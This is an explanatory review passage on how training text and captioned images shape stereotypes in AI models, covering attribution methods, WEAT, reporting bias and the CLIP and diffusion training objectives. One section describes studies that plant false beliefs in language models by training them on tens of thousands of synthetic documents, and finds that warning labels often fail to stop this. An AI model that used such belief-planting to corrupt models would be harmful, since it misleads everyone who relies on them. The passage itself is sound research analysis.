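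Many matches together are stronger evidence than one. GPT-4o gave about 180 genuine references. If Wikipedia had played no part, but each reference had a 95% chance of appearing there anyway, one would expect about nine to be missing from it. Finding none missing would then be fairly good evidence that Wikipedia was a source. If the chance were 99%, one would expect about two to be missing, and finding none would mean little. Spennemann did not estimate this chance. It may well be high, because the 2023 analysis also counted sister projects such as Wikidata, a database with records for tens of millions of scholarly articles.

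A better test would compare books that are cited on Wikipedia but rarely mentioned elsewhere with books that are often mentioned elsewhere but not on Wikipedia. A model that relied on Wikipedia should name the first group more readily.

Two other findings have the same weakness. In 2023, GPT-3.5 invented 29% of its references on archaeological theory but 85% of those on Australian archaeology, and it did better on subjects with more Wikipedia text. The rest of the web probably covers those subjects more too. ScholarGPT advertises access to Google Scholar and other databases, and it dated every reference 2024 or 2025, sometimes falsely. Its genuine references may have come from a live search rather than from training.

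Even a proven link to Wikipedia would apply only to a model's bibliographies. The model could take its list of books on Australian archaeology from Wikipedia and its descriptions of Aboriginal people from newspapers. Spennemann's work on generated pictures of librarians and curators, discussed in a later section, deals more directly with stereotypes.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek come from competing companies, but the publication dates of their references are spread over the decades in almost the same way. About 39% are from the 2000s, roughly a quarter are from the 2010s, and none are from the 2020s. A book needs years to collect mentions, so a model that is more likely to cite often-mentioned works will tend to cite older ones.

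### Comparing outputs with a century of scholarship

Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, studied whether models describe people in outdated ways. They chose Neanderthals, whom nineteenth-century researchers saw as crude and brutish but many archaeologists now credit with much more complex behaviour. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 paragraphs about a day in a Neanderthal's life and DALL·E 3 make 400 images. Half of the prompts asked for expert knowledge. DALL·E 3 normally rewrites prompts before drawing, so for half of the images they told it to use their wording unchanged.

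For comparison, they collected 2,063 abstracts published between 1923 and 2023 from the journal archive JSTOR. They used CLIP to turn every paragraph, image and abstract into an embedding, then measured the distance between each output and each year's abstracts. They took the average of the 20 closest years as the output's "age". By this measure, the paragraphs resembled scholarship from the early 1960s, DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts resembled scholarship from the early 1970s, and the images resembled scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

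These dates are easy to misread. An output that resembled only the latest scholarship would be dated to about 2013, the average of the last 20 years. One that resembled no particular period would be dated to the 1970s or early 1980s, near the middle of the range, so the date for the rewritten prompts may mean very little. The paragraphs' date is further from the middle, but years with few abstracts, presumably the early ones, have more erratic averages and so appear more often among the closest years. CLIP also processes only 77 tokens of text at a time, fewer than most abstracts contain, so the comparison may reflect only their opening sentences.

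Magnani and Clindaniel also used software to sort the abstracts into groups by content. In the finer of two sortings, 96% of the abstracts fit a group, while 82% of the ordinary paragraphs and 51% of the "expert" ones fell outside every group. Magnani and Clindaniel take this as a sign of low correspondence with scholarship, but a paragraph can fall outside the groups without contradicting the research. An abstract typically reports a finding about genes or stone tools, while these paragraphs tell a story about breakfast and hunting. A story that an archaeologist wrote for a museum might also fall outside the groups, but the study included no such texts.

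The researchers' own reading of the most typical outputs is more informative about stereotypes. Muscular men dominated all four representative images, and only one image showed a child. The figures were mostly stooped and hairy, with exaggerated brows, and looked more like drawings from the early twentieth century than like anything in current research. The CLIP measure had dated the images to around 1990, so it evidently did not detect this resemblance. The thatched roofs, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, by contrast, were far too modern. The stereotypes were milder in the generated paragraphs, though one described men hunting large game while women and older children gathered plants.

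Magnani and Clindaniel expect that restricted access to research explains much of this. Older publications are out of copyright and easy to collect, while many newer ones are behind paywalls. When they tried to download full articles for their own study, they obtained only 378, most from 1927 or earlier. They assume that OpenAI's training data also favor older publications, but they could not check this.

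Access to full articles may not determine what the models learned. The abstracts of paywalled papers are usually free to read, so a model could learn the newer conclusions from them. Open access also produced a second rise in available articles from the early 2000s. If access to full articles were decisive, one would expect the models to resemble scholarship from before 1928 or after 2000, not from the 1960s. An average of very old and very recent years could also fall in the 1960s, but researchers can't tell from the average alone whether that happened.

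Popular imagery seems to explain the generated pictures better than paywalls do. DALL·E 3 learned from images with captions, and the web's pictures of Neanderthals include cartoons, film stills and photographs of museum displays. In the early twentieth century, natural history museums in New York and Chicago exhibited hunched, simply clothed Neanderthal figures. Scholars have never claimed that Neanderthals had glass, so paywalls can't explain the glass in the generated pictures either. It may come from pictures of much later villages.

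The wording of the prompts also affected the results, at least for the text. Asking for expertise reduced the share of paragraphs that fell into no group from 82% to 51%, with no change in the training data. "A day in the life" suggests a story, and "digital art" the style of a fantasy illustration. DALL·E 3's rewriting of the prompts added details such as "rough and sturdy attire" and primitive shelters, but it moved the estimated date of the ordinary images by less than two years, from 1987 to 1986. To separate the effect of access to recent papers from these other influences, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without those papers.

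### Tracing a picture to its training examples

Data attribution comes closer to that kind of experiment. For a given generated picture, it looks for the training images without which the model could not have produced it. The direct method would be to remove a set of images, retrain the model, try the same prompt again, and repeat this for every possible set. No one can afford to do so. Recent methods estimate the answer by reversing the procedure, making the model forget the generated picture and then checking which training images it has forgotten along with it:

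1. Take a generated picture and its prompt.
2. Adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that it gets worse at reproducing that picture, while preserving as much as possible of everything else it has learned.
3. Measure how well the original and the adjusted model can each reconstruct every training image after the addition of noise.
4. Rank the training images by how much worse the reconstruction has become.

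If L is the reconstruction error, θ the original model and θ′ the adjusted one, the score of a training image z is

score(z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

and a high score suggests that the image had a strong influence.

The third step makes this slow. For a model trained on 100,000 images, one query takes 2.28 hours, while generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) did most of the computation in advance. They generated 5,000 pictures and used the slow method to rank 10,000 similar training images by their influence on each. They then trained a small network on nearly all of these rankings. The network converts images and captions into embeddings that are close together if one image influenced the other, which is not quite the same as the images looking alike. An ordinary similarity search can then find the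 influential images in 18.7 milliseconds.

Researchers used retraining to check a fast and a slow method of ranking training images. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 4,000 training images that a method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch, and measured how much the error on that picture rose. The error rose by 0.0094 with the fast method's selection, 0.0107 with the slow method's, and 0.0035 with 4,000 random images removed. The fast method therefore keeps about four fifths of the slow method's advantage over random removal.

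Such retraining would have taken too much computation for Stable Diffusion, so Wang and colleagues could check only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one. They limited the check to 100,000 candidates per picture from a LAION dataset of 400 million. Agreement between the methods is not evidence that the slow one is accurate for a model of that size. The rankings for Stable Diffusion also followed the similarity of the captions more than that of the images. This may reflect how the model works, or it may be a flaw in the slow method that the fast one reproduces.

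### Whether famous photographs have more influence

If pictures repeated often in training data have more influence on a generator, the world's most famous photographs should be easy to find in its output. In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, van Noord and Garcia (2025) tested this with 26 of them, including the raising of the flag on Iwo Jima and the man in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square. All 26 are in LAION-5B. They prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the name of each photograph, the name preceded by "a photograph of", and a description of the scene. They made 50 images per prompt and averaged the attribution scores.

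Van Noord and Garcia used an older attribution method that learns from pictures a generator has made as variants of a known original. It searched one million images plus the 26 icons and gave each a probability of influence from 0 to 100. Only 8 icons reached a score of 1 with either form of the name, compared with 18 with the descriptions. They conclude that iconic images have no obvious influence on generation.

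The results can be read less negatively. Seven icons scored above 10 with a description, and the portrait of Che Guevara reached 69 when the prompt included his name. The published scores include no matched set of ordinary photographs, so they can't show whether fame raises the scores. In one case where the method found influence, the vulture and the starving child, the generated picture had the same subject as the original but a different composition and style. The method may have detected the similar subject rather than a causal link.

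However, a small survey is consistent with their conclusion. Eight volunteers said they recognised the original behind 13% of the images made from names and 26% of those made from descriptions. One possible reason for these low rates is that developers often remove duplicates, which would reduce thousands of copies of a famous photograph to a few.

In the result most relevant to stereotypes, van Noord and Garcia report that prompts containing the word "migrant" always produced a person with dark skin, even when the prompt named *Migrant Mother*, Dorothea Lange's 1936 portrait of a destitute woman with her children. Most viewers take the woman to be white. The many other captions containing "migrant" apparently influenced the model more than this photograph did, although it is one of the best known of the twentieth century. This is an inference from the output, since nobody counted those captions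 or retrained the model without them.

Attribution methods are difficult to use for explaining stereotypes because they rank the training images behind a single picture, while a stereotype is a tendency across many pictures. If a generator draws nurses as women, thousands of image–caption pairs may each have contributed a little, and the top five results for one nurse would reveal almost nothing about the pattern. Wang and colleagues note that their fast method learns only the order of the images, so it also loses information about whether influence was concentrated in a few images or spread over many.

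Outsiders can apply attribution to early versions of Stable Diffusion but not to OpenAI's or Google's generators. For those, they must assume that similar training has similar effects. Even for an open generator, attribution covers only the image–caption pairs, so it would miss anything a language model had learned from Wikipedia and written into the prompt.

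## How text sources shape a language model's stereotypes

Experiments suggest that a model's stereotypes depend at least as much on which people a text source covers and what it mentions about them as on how rude it is about them. Most of the studies that compare sources used small models from before 2025, so they are better evidence for how the effect works than for how large it is in a current model.

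### How repeated words become an association

The clearest case is an older kind of software that gives every word one fixed embedding, whichever sentence the word appears in. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, analysed a method of this kind called GloVe. It begins with a table of co-occurrences. For each pair of words i and j, the entry X_ij is a weighted count of how often j appears within eight words of i. Training then searches for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

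w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j = log X_ij

Here w_i is the embedding of word i, u_j is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour, and b_i and c_j account for some words being common everywhere. The product w_i · u_j is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

Suppose "she" appears near "nurse" 1,000 times in a corpus and "he" appears near it 100 times. The natural logarithms of those counts differ by 2.3, so training pushes the embedding of "nurse" towards "she" until its dot product with "she" exceeds its dot product with "he" by about that much. The difference will be somewhat larger if "he" is more common than "she" in the corpus overall, because 100 appearances are then even further below the number expected by chance.

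Words can also become associated indirectly. "Midwife" may seldom appear beside "she" in a small corpus, but it appears near some of the same words as "nurse", such as "ward" and "patient". The two words therefore have similar embeddings, so "midwife" is closer to the female words too.

A current language model computes new numbers to represent a word each time the word appears, using the whole passage around it, so a table of how often words appear together can't describe what the model has learned. But frequent pairings still help it predict text.

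### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a way to measure such associations, the Word Embedding Association Test. It needs two sets of target words, S and T, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. For each target word c, the test compares its average cosine similarity to the two attribute sets:

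g(c) = mean of cos(c, a) for a in A − mean of cos(c, b) for b in B

The score, called the effect size, is then

(mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / standard deviation of g over S and T together

The following numbers are invented. A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman".

| Target word | Mean similarity to A | Mean similarity to B | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
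| chemistry | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| poetry | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| dance | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.12 |

The science words have a mean g of 0.12 and the arts words a mean of −0.08, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.124, so the effect size is 0.20 / 0.124, or about 1.6. An effect size of zero would mean no difference between science and arts, and the maximum is 2.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score measure how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If every g in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6. The score is also relative, so it would be positive even if physics were closer to the female words than to the male ones, as long as poetry were even closer to the female words.

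Caliskan and colleagues found that embeddings trained on large public corpora reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test, which relies on reaction times. This match makes it plausible that associations in embeddings reflect something real about a culture, but researchers can't tell from it which texts are responsible.

### What writers leave out

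A corpus can teach a model a false association even if every sentence in it is true and none is unkind. A newspaper might mention a burglar's nationality only when the burglar is foreign. If local people commit 90 of a year's 100 burglaries and foreigners commit ten, the paper's archive will describe ten burglars as foreign and none as local. A model trained on that archive would associate burglary with foreigners.

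Text is subject to reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013, so how often writers mention something doesn't reliably reflect how common it is. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two standard examples, that writers rarely state that grass is green and that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes the habit of leaving out the obvious to a conversational rule against telling people what they already know. It compares the typical colours people gave for objects with the colours mentioned in text. As this explanation would predict, the text was generally a better guide to objects that come in several colours than to objects with one typical colour.

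People who learn from language have the same difficulty. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

Reporting bias can weaken or strengthen stereotypes. The phrase "male nurse" makes men look more common in nursing than they are. But English also makes writers choose a pronoun, so "the nurse said she was tired" records the nurse's sex even if the writer didn't consider it worth reporting. A model can therefore learn a nurse's sex from pronouns when no adjective states it. This may be why models still associate nurses with women even though the phrase "female nurse" is rare.

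Larger models seem less affected by some reporting biases. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) summarises earlier work which found that language models of that time estimated common but unstated facts fairly well but overestimated very rare ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, on the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from words appearing next to each other. A model can learn the colour of grass indirectly, for instance from comparisons with limes or emeralds. The newspaper's archive contains no such indirect evidence about the 90 local burglars, so a larger model trained on it could not correct the error.

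### Which documents raise or lower the score

Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to the association between science and men. As with pictures, retraining without each document in turn would take far too long. Instead, they subtracted each document's word co-occurrences from the corpus totals, approximated how the embeddings of the test words would change, and recomputed the effect size.

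Researchers trained some models on Simple English Wikipedia, a separate and much smaller edition for learners, with 29,344 articles and 17 million words. They trained others on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Both sets of models associated science with men and the arts with women, with an effect size of 0.96 for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the newspaper. These figures don't show that the newspaper was more stereotyped, because the researchers used different settings for the two, and repeated training on the same text moved each score by more than 0.1.

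The researchers checked their estimates by removing sets of documents and training new embeddings. The estimated and actual changes agreed almost perfectly. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles that most raised the score cut it by 40%, and removing the top 100, a third of one percent of the corpus, reversed it. The result for 100 articles is more reliable, because two of the study's four ten-article removals did not pass a significance test. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07%, also reversed the score, whereas removing 10,000 at random made no significant difference.

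The articles that raised the score were mostly respectful accounts of men's work. Several were obituaries of astronomers, and another reported the election of 60 new members to the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. The articles that lowered it included interviews with women doctors and scientists. The second most influential of these, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", was about unequal pay and recognition.

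Some of the other articles show that the score has little to do with an article's views. The article that lowered the score most was about the risks of hormone therapy, and several others that lowered it reported studies of oestrogen. These articles presumably lowered the score because they mention women and research in the same sentences. A report on Einstein's letters about an unhappy love affair also lowered it, since "Einstein" is one of the test's science words. A listing for an astronomy event by a group for women in science raised it.

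The reversal required so few articles partly because of a weakness in the test. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets, and Brunet and colleagues found that the embeddings of rare words changed most when documents were removed. A word that appears only a few hundred times gets its embedding from a few hundred passages, yet the test gives it the same weight as "he". Deleting 0.07% of a current model's training text would therefore not necessarily remove its stereotypes about scientists. The effect also appeared in word2vec, another embedding method, but required more deletions. Removing 10,000 articles, 0.7% of the newspaper corpus, reduced the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11.

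### When a text describes or rejects a stereotype

Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase and mentioning it. Someone who writes "women are bad at maths" uses the stereotype, while someone who writes "many teachers wrongly believed that women are bad at maths" mentions it. An encyclopaedia has to mention many stereotypes, and Wikipedia has whole articles about stereotypes of particular groups.

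GloVe does not distinguish the two sentences as a reader would. Both put "women", "bad" and "maths" within eight words of each other, so both add to the same counts, and "wrongly" is counted as just another neighbour. An article that rejects a stereotype can therefore strengthen it. The glass-ceiling article had the opposite effect, apparently because it involved a different kind of stereotype. Criticism of a stereotype that attaches a trait to a group repeats the pairing, whereas a complaint that a group is left out of a field, as with women and astronomy, adds the pairing that was missing.

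Current models take account of word order, so in principle they can learn how "wrongly" changes the meaning of a sentence, but they don't do this reliably. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that older models, which learned by filling in hidden words, often ignored "not" and completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models still repeat the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question is negated, for example by giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Those figures measure how trained models answer questions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have directly tested the separate question of whether a model learns a claim from a text that denies it.

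In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on documents that supported a false claim. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in as many ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible ones about recent events to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They tested whether the model gave answers consistent with the claim, applied it in related tasks and defended it when challenged. The model did all three for most of the plausible claims.

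In one variant, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones, even though it easily identified the documents as false when asked about them. The researchers prevented belief in all the claims only by training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true.

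*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The model was trained on documents containing fictional claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. When the documents began and ended with strong warnings that the content was fictional, the model identified the claims as fictional in about 9% of its answers, averaged over four tests. Without warnings, the average was about 15%, though most of the difference comes from one test with very uncertain results. Penman then trained a separate module that alters the adjustments made to the model while it learns from a document. With this module and no warnings in the text, the model called the content fictional about 91% of the time. The model could evidently store a claim together with the fact that it is fictional, but ordinary training on labelled documents did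 not make it do so.

The wording of a denial may matter. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan describes informal experiments in which a plain statement that a document was false had little effect, while a denial by a credible expert or attribution to a known fiction writer reduced belief considerably. This evidence is weak but relevant, because encyclopaedias commonly reject stereotypes by citing experts.

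These experiments bear on stereotypes only indirectly, because they tested factual claims. Their documents also argued for the claim throughout, with a warning attached, while a critical article about a stereotype argues against it and explains where it came from. That should give the model much more to learn from than a warning does. However, Slocum and colleagues found that a claim took hold more easily if the model already assigned it a fairly high probability, and these were the claims for which warnings failed. A model is likely to assign a widespread stereotype such a probability before it is trained on any criticism of it. To test this directly, researchers could invent a social group, train one copy of a model on texts that attribute a trait to the group and another on texts that report and reject the same belief, and then ask both copies to describe a member.

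In the same study, it made no difference whether the documents attributed their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat. If stereotypes behave the same way, a source's reputation would add little to the influence of its text. Repetition mattered more. The model usually learned a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and it could learn plausible claims from fewer documents read several times, which is how many developers treat Wikipedia. Paraphrases of a single text were enough for the model to answer direct questions in line with the claim, but it needed varied documents to apply the claim in other contexts. A belief about nurses that appears in novels, news and biographies might therefore influence the model more widely than one that appears in only one kind of source.

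### Comparing 39 existing models

The studies above varied documents. Others compare whole corpora, which is easiest to do with existing models. For *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) collected 39 masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They measured how often each model scored the stereotypical sentence in a pair above its opposite, with 50% meaning no preference. They then used 30 features of the models, such as size and training corpora, to predict these percentages.

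The corpora were poor predictors. The statistical model explained 59% of the variation on one set of sentence pairs and 65% on the other with all features included, and 63% and 61% without the corpora. Without the training objectives, the exact tasks on which developers train a model, its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Size and tokenization, the method of splitting text into pieces, also mattered.

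The source of the text may still matter. These predictions covered only the roughly twenty general-purpose English models, and nearly all had trained on Wikipedia. A feature that every model shares can't explain why they differ, however strong its effect. Features also tend to occur together. The BERT models, which Google introduced in 2018, use one tokenization method and trained on books and Wikipedia. The RoBERTa models use another and added news and web text. In a statistical model, a difference that comes from the text can therefore look like an effect of tokenization. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few models for firm numerical conclusions.

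Their averages give a rough comparison by type of text. On one benchmark, models trained on social media chose the stereotypical sentence 53.3% of the time, slightly less than the 54.2% for general-purpose models. On the other, the social-media models scored higher, at 57.4% compared with 56.1%. The social-media group was not clearly worse overall, even though one of its models had been trained on abusive Reddit posts. Multilingual models scored lower than English ones on both benchmarks, perhaps because stereotypes from different cultures partly cancel out, or because the models had learned less about each language.

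### Further training on different newspapers

An experiment can avoid this confusion by starting from the same model each time. In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) briefly trained each of five models further on 4,354 articles from a single news source, doing this separately for the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart.

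They then had the models complete questions such as "Why are police officers so ...?" To find the words that were typical of a group, they compared each word's probability in that question with its probability when the group was hidden:

typicality = log( P(word | group named) / P(word | group hidden) )

A word like "good" fits almost any group, so it gets a low score. "Strict" gets a high score for parents if the model assigns it a much higher probability for them than for people in general.

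The answers changed quickly, in some cases after only about 1,000 articles. RoBERTa's typical words for the police included "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly" after training on the *New Yorker*, and "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after training on Fox News. BERT began to associate black women with "violent" after training on Fox News and Breitbart, but not after training on the other three sources. Training on Reuters reduced the number of common human stereotypes that BERT reproduced, out of about 2,000 that the researchers had collected from search-engine suggestions.

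White Americans became associated with "racist" after training on the *Guardian* or Breitbart, but not after training on either of the two sources politically between them. This is hard to explain by political opinion. Writers at the *Guardian* and Breitbart may well have paired the words for opposite reasons, some to report racism and others to object to accusations of it. Nobody checked the articles, but a model that learns mainly from word pairings would form the same association in both cases.

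The study shows that a modest amount of text can change a model's stereotypes, but it gives weaker evidence that a particular newspaper caused a particular change. The researchers chose the examples because they were interesting, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about the newspapers. Associations with emotions shifted whichever source they used, and training on fewer articles did not always produce a smaller shift, so part of the change probably comes from further training on any text. A control group trained on cookery or weather reports would have shown how large that part is. The comparison of the original models also supports Zhou and colleagues on the importance of model size. The base and large versions of the same model, trained on identical text, had almost unrelated patterns of emotion towards social groups.

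### Why a polite source can still teach stereotypes

The most direct comparison of Wikipedia with web pages comes from Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), who trained twelve BERT models from scratch for *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. The models came in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters. At each size, one model learned from English Common Crawl text, one from English Wikipedia, and one from both in alternation.

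The researchers report that larger models became more toxic if they were trained on Common Crawl and more gender-stereotyped if they were trained on Wikipedia. "Toxicity" here means negative sentiment. The researchers had each model complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as Muslim, elderly or gay people, and used a classifier to score the most probable words. Negative sentiment tended to rise with model size on all three kinds of training data, not only Common Crawl, though it was highest for Common Crawl and lowest for Wikipedia. Models trained on Common Crawl often produced insults such as "stupid" and "insane", while those trained on Wikipedia produced "injured" and "wounded", which are negative but not abusive.

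For gender, the researchers used 28 occupations and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". If p is the probability of a pronoun when the sentence names the occupation and π its probability when the occupation is hidden, the gap is

log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

The gaps grew with model size for the models trained on Wikipedia, but Ali and colleagues call the increase slight and present it in a graph without numerical values. The gaps seemed to shrink with size for the models trained on Common Crawl and showed no consistent trend for those trained on the mixture. There was only one model for each combination of size and text, so a slight trend over four sizes could be due to chance.

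The researchers also counted pronouns near occupations. Masculine pronouns were more common in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl for each of the ten occupations they list, though the difference was statistically significant only for "professor" and "teacher". Feminine pronouns were significantly more common in Common Crawl near "nurse" and "teacher", so the web text was more stereotyped about nurses. The paper also counts the association of teachers with men as a stereotype, although it is hardly one in English-speaking countries.

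These counts fit Wikipedia's surplus of biographies of men, but the surplus can't explain the gender gaps alone, because the formula corrects for it. For example, a model might exactly reproduce the proportions of an encyclopaedia in which women have 20% of the biographies. If 20% of the painters are women, the gap for painters is zero. If only 10% of the physicists are women, their gap is log(0.1/0.2) − log(0.9/0.8), or about −0.8, which counts as a male association. If 40% of the novelists are women, their gap is about +1.0, a female association, even though most of the novelists are men. The gaps arise because women are scarcer in some occupations than in others. The score doesn't measure a general shortage of women, even though that shortage would make the model write "he" far too often.

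Wikipedia's biographies can contribute to stereotypes even if none contains a rude or false sentence, because some biographies have never been written. Wikipedia's low negative sentiment suggests that deleting insults has an effect, but moderators can't fill these gaps by deleting text. Similarly, a filter for abusive language would keep all the obituaries that raised the score in the *New York Times*.

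Ali and colleagues suggest that mixing in a moderated source might reduce bias, and their mixed models fell between the other two on negative sentiment. But training alternated between the sources, so half of the steps used Wikipedia, several times the highest share in any published recipe for a large model. Wikipedia's share in Olmo 3 is 0.04%, and its polite text would probably have much less effect at that level.

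The size of the models is another reason for caution. The largest had 110 million parameters, and all of them were trained for only 8,000 steps. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones retained false claims from their training text at least as firmly as the smaller ones. It is uncertain whether greater size would also widen the gap between "he" and "she" for a physicist, because a larger model can learn the proportions in its text more exactly, and those proportions differ between sources.

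## How captioned images teach a model what groups look like

A captioned photograph of a person pairs the caption's words with an apparent sex, age and skin colour, and image models learn from millions of these pairs. In LAION-400M, an early LAION dataset, the pairings predict fairly well which social roles a model associates with women and which with men, but the evidence on race is much weaker.

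### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP has two parts, one that turns pictures into embeddings and one that does the same for text. In each training step it receives a batch of N image–caption pairs and scores every picture against every caption:

s_ij = cos(picture i, caption j) / τ

The temperature τ is a number that the model also learns, and a small τ spreads the scores further apart. Training adjusts both parts of the model to reduce the loss

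L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for picture i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the correct picture for caption i. The loss is low when each picture scores much higher with its own caption than with any other.

Suppose a batch has three pairs of images and captions. The images show a woman in a nurse's uniform, a man under a car, and a bowl of soup. The scores below are invented.

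| Picture | "a nurse at work" | "a mechanic at work" | "tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in uniform | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Man under a car | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Bowl of soup | 1 | 0 | 5 |

For the picture of the woman in uniform, the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the correct caption gets a probability of 54.6/77.4, or 0.71. The correct captions for the other two pictures get 0.84 and 0.98. In the other direction, the correct pictures for the three captions get 0.84, 0.72 and 0.96. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, which is 0.18. A model that scored every combination equally would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

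The largest remaining error is the score of 3 between the woman and the mechanic's caption, so training pushes that score down. The uniform and the car are enough to tell the two pictures apart, but the model can also use any other difference, including the woman's face. If most nurses in other batches are also women, linking women's faces to the word "nurse" keeps lowering the loss. This link is most useful when a photograph shows only a face. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to rule out 32,767 wrong captions for each picture, and even a weak clue helped.

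A model that minimised this loss perfectly would give each pair the score

log( P(picture, caption) / (P(picture) × P(caption)) ) + constant

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Suppose women appear in 45% of the pictures that show people of only one sex, but in 80% of those with "nurse" in the caption. The ideal score for "nurse" is then higher with women than with men by log(0.80/0.45) − log(0.20/0.55), or about 1.6. The formula corrects for how common each kind of picture is, so a general surplus of men would not by itself make CLIP associate every word with men.

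### What a diffusion model learns from the same pairs

A diffusion model learns to estimate noise. Training software takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε

Early steps have a small b_t and leave the picture almost clean, while late steps leave almost nothing but noise. The model receives the noisy picture, the step number t and the caption's embedding c, and its loss is the squared difference between the real noise and its estimate:

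‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖²

When the model generates a picture, it subtracts part of its noise estimate at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computing power.

The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. If noise almost completely hides a picture captioned "a nurse", the estimate with the smallest average error is the average of all the training pictures of nurses that could be underneath. If 80% of those pictures show women, the average looks more like a woman. During generation, the estimate gradually becomes a picture of one particular person, and a perfectly trained model would draw a woman in 80% of its pictures of nurses.

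An ideal diffusion model would also reproduce a general surplus of men in its training data, because it learns actual proportions, whereas CLIP learns departures from chance. Given the prompt "a person", it would draw men as often as they appear in training images with similar captions. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so it can acquire both kinds of imbalance. The section on exaggeration covers how far real models depart from these ideals.

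### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

For years, nobody knew how many men and women the large image datasets showed. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the visible people in the 376 million image-caption pairs from that dataset that they could still download in September 2022. Detection software found 276.8 million people. The researchers discarded anyone whose bounding box was less than 30 pixels wide or high, because at that size software no longer reliably matched human judgements of gender. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. In a manual check of 200 pictures, the software had found every person, with no false detections, in 82.5% of them.

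To label gender, the researchers first had three AI models that can interpret pictures sort 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They then trained a faster classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labeled the same way, and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier matched the models' labels 97% of the time on new boxes and matched human labels 90% and 95% of the time on two other datasets.

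They labelled race in a similar way, using seven categories that mix skin colour, region and ethnicity. For each category, they found pictures whose captions contained a related country name or ethnic term. They kept a person as a training example only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This rule kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier reached 87% accuracy on new examples selected in the same way.

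Two people then labelled 648 pictures by hand. Whenever they and the classifier both labelled someone as a man or a woman, they agreed, but they disagreed about unclear and mixed cases. For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 between the classifier and the human labellers, and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people about perceived race about as well as they agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was very high.

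Despite this agreement, the researchers' choice of examples may still be biased. A caption is more likely to contain "Egyptian" if the picture shows a street in Cairo than if it shows an accountant of Egyptian descent in a London office. The classifier may therefore recognise headscarves and robes better than faces, and find Middle Eastern people more often in news photographs than in office portraits.

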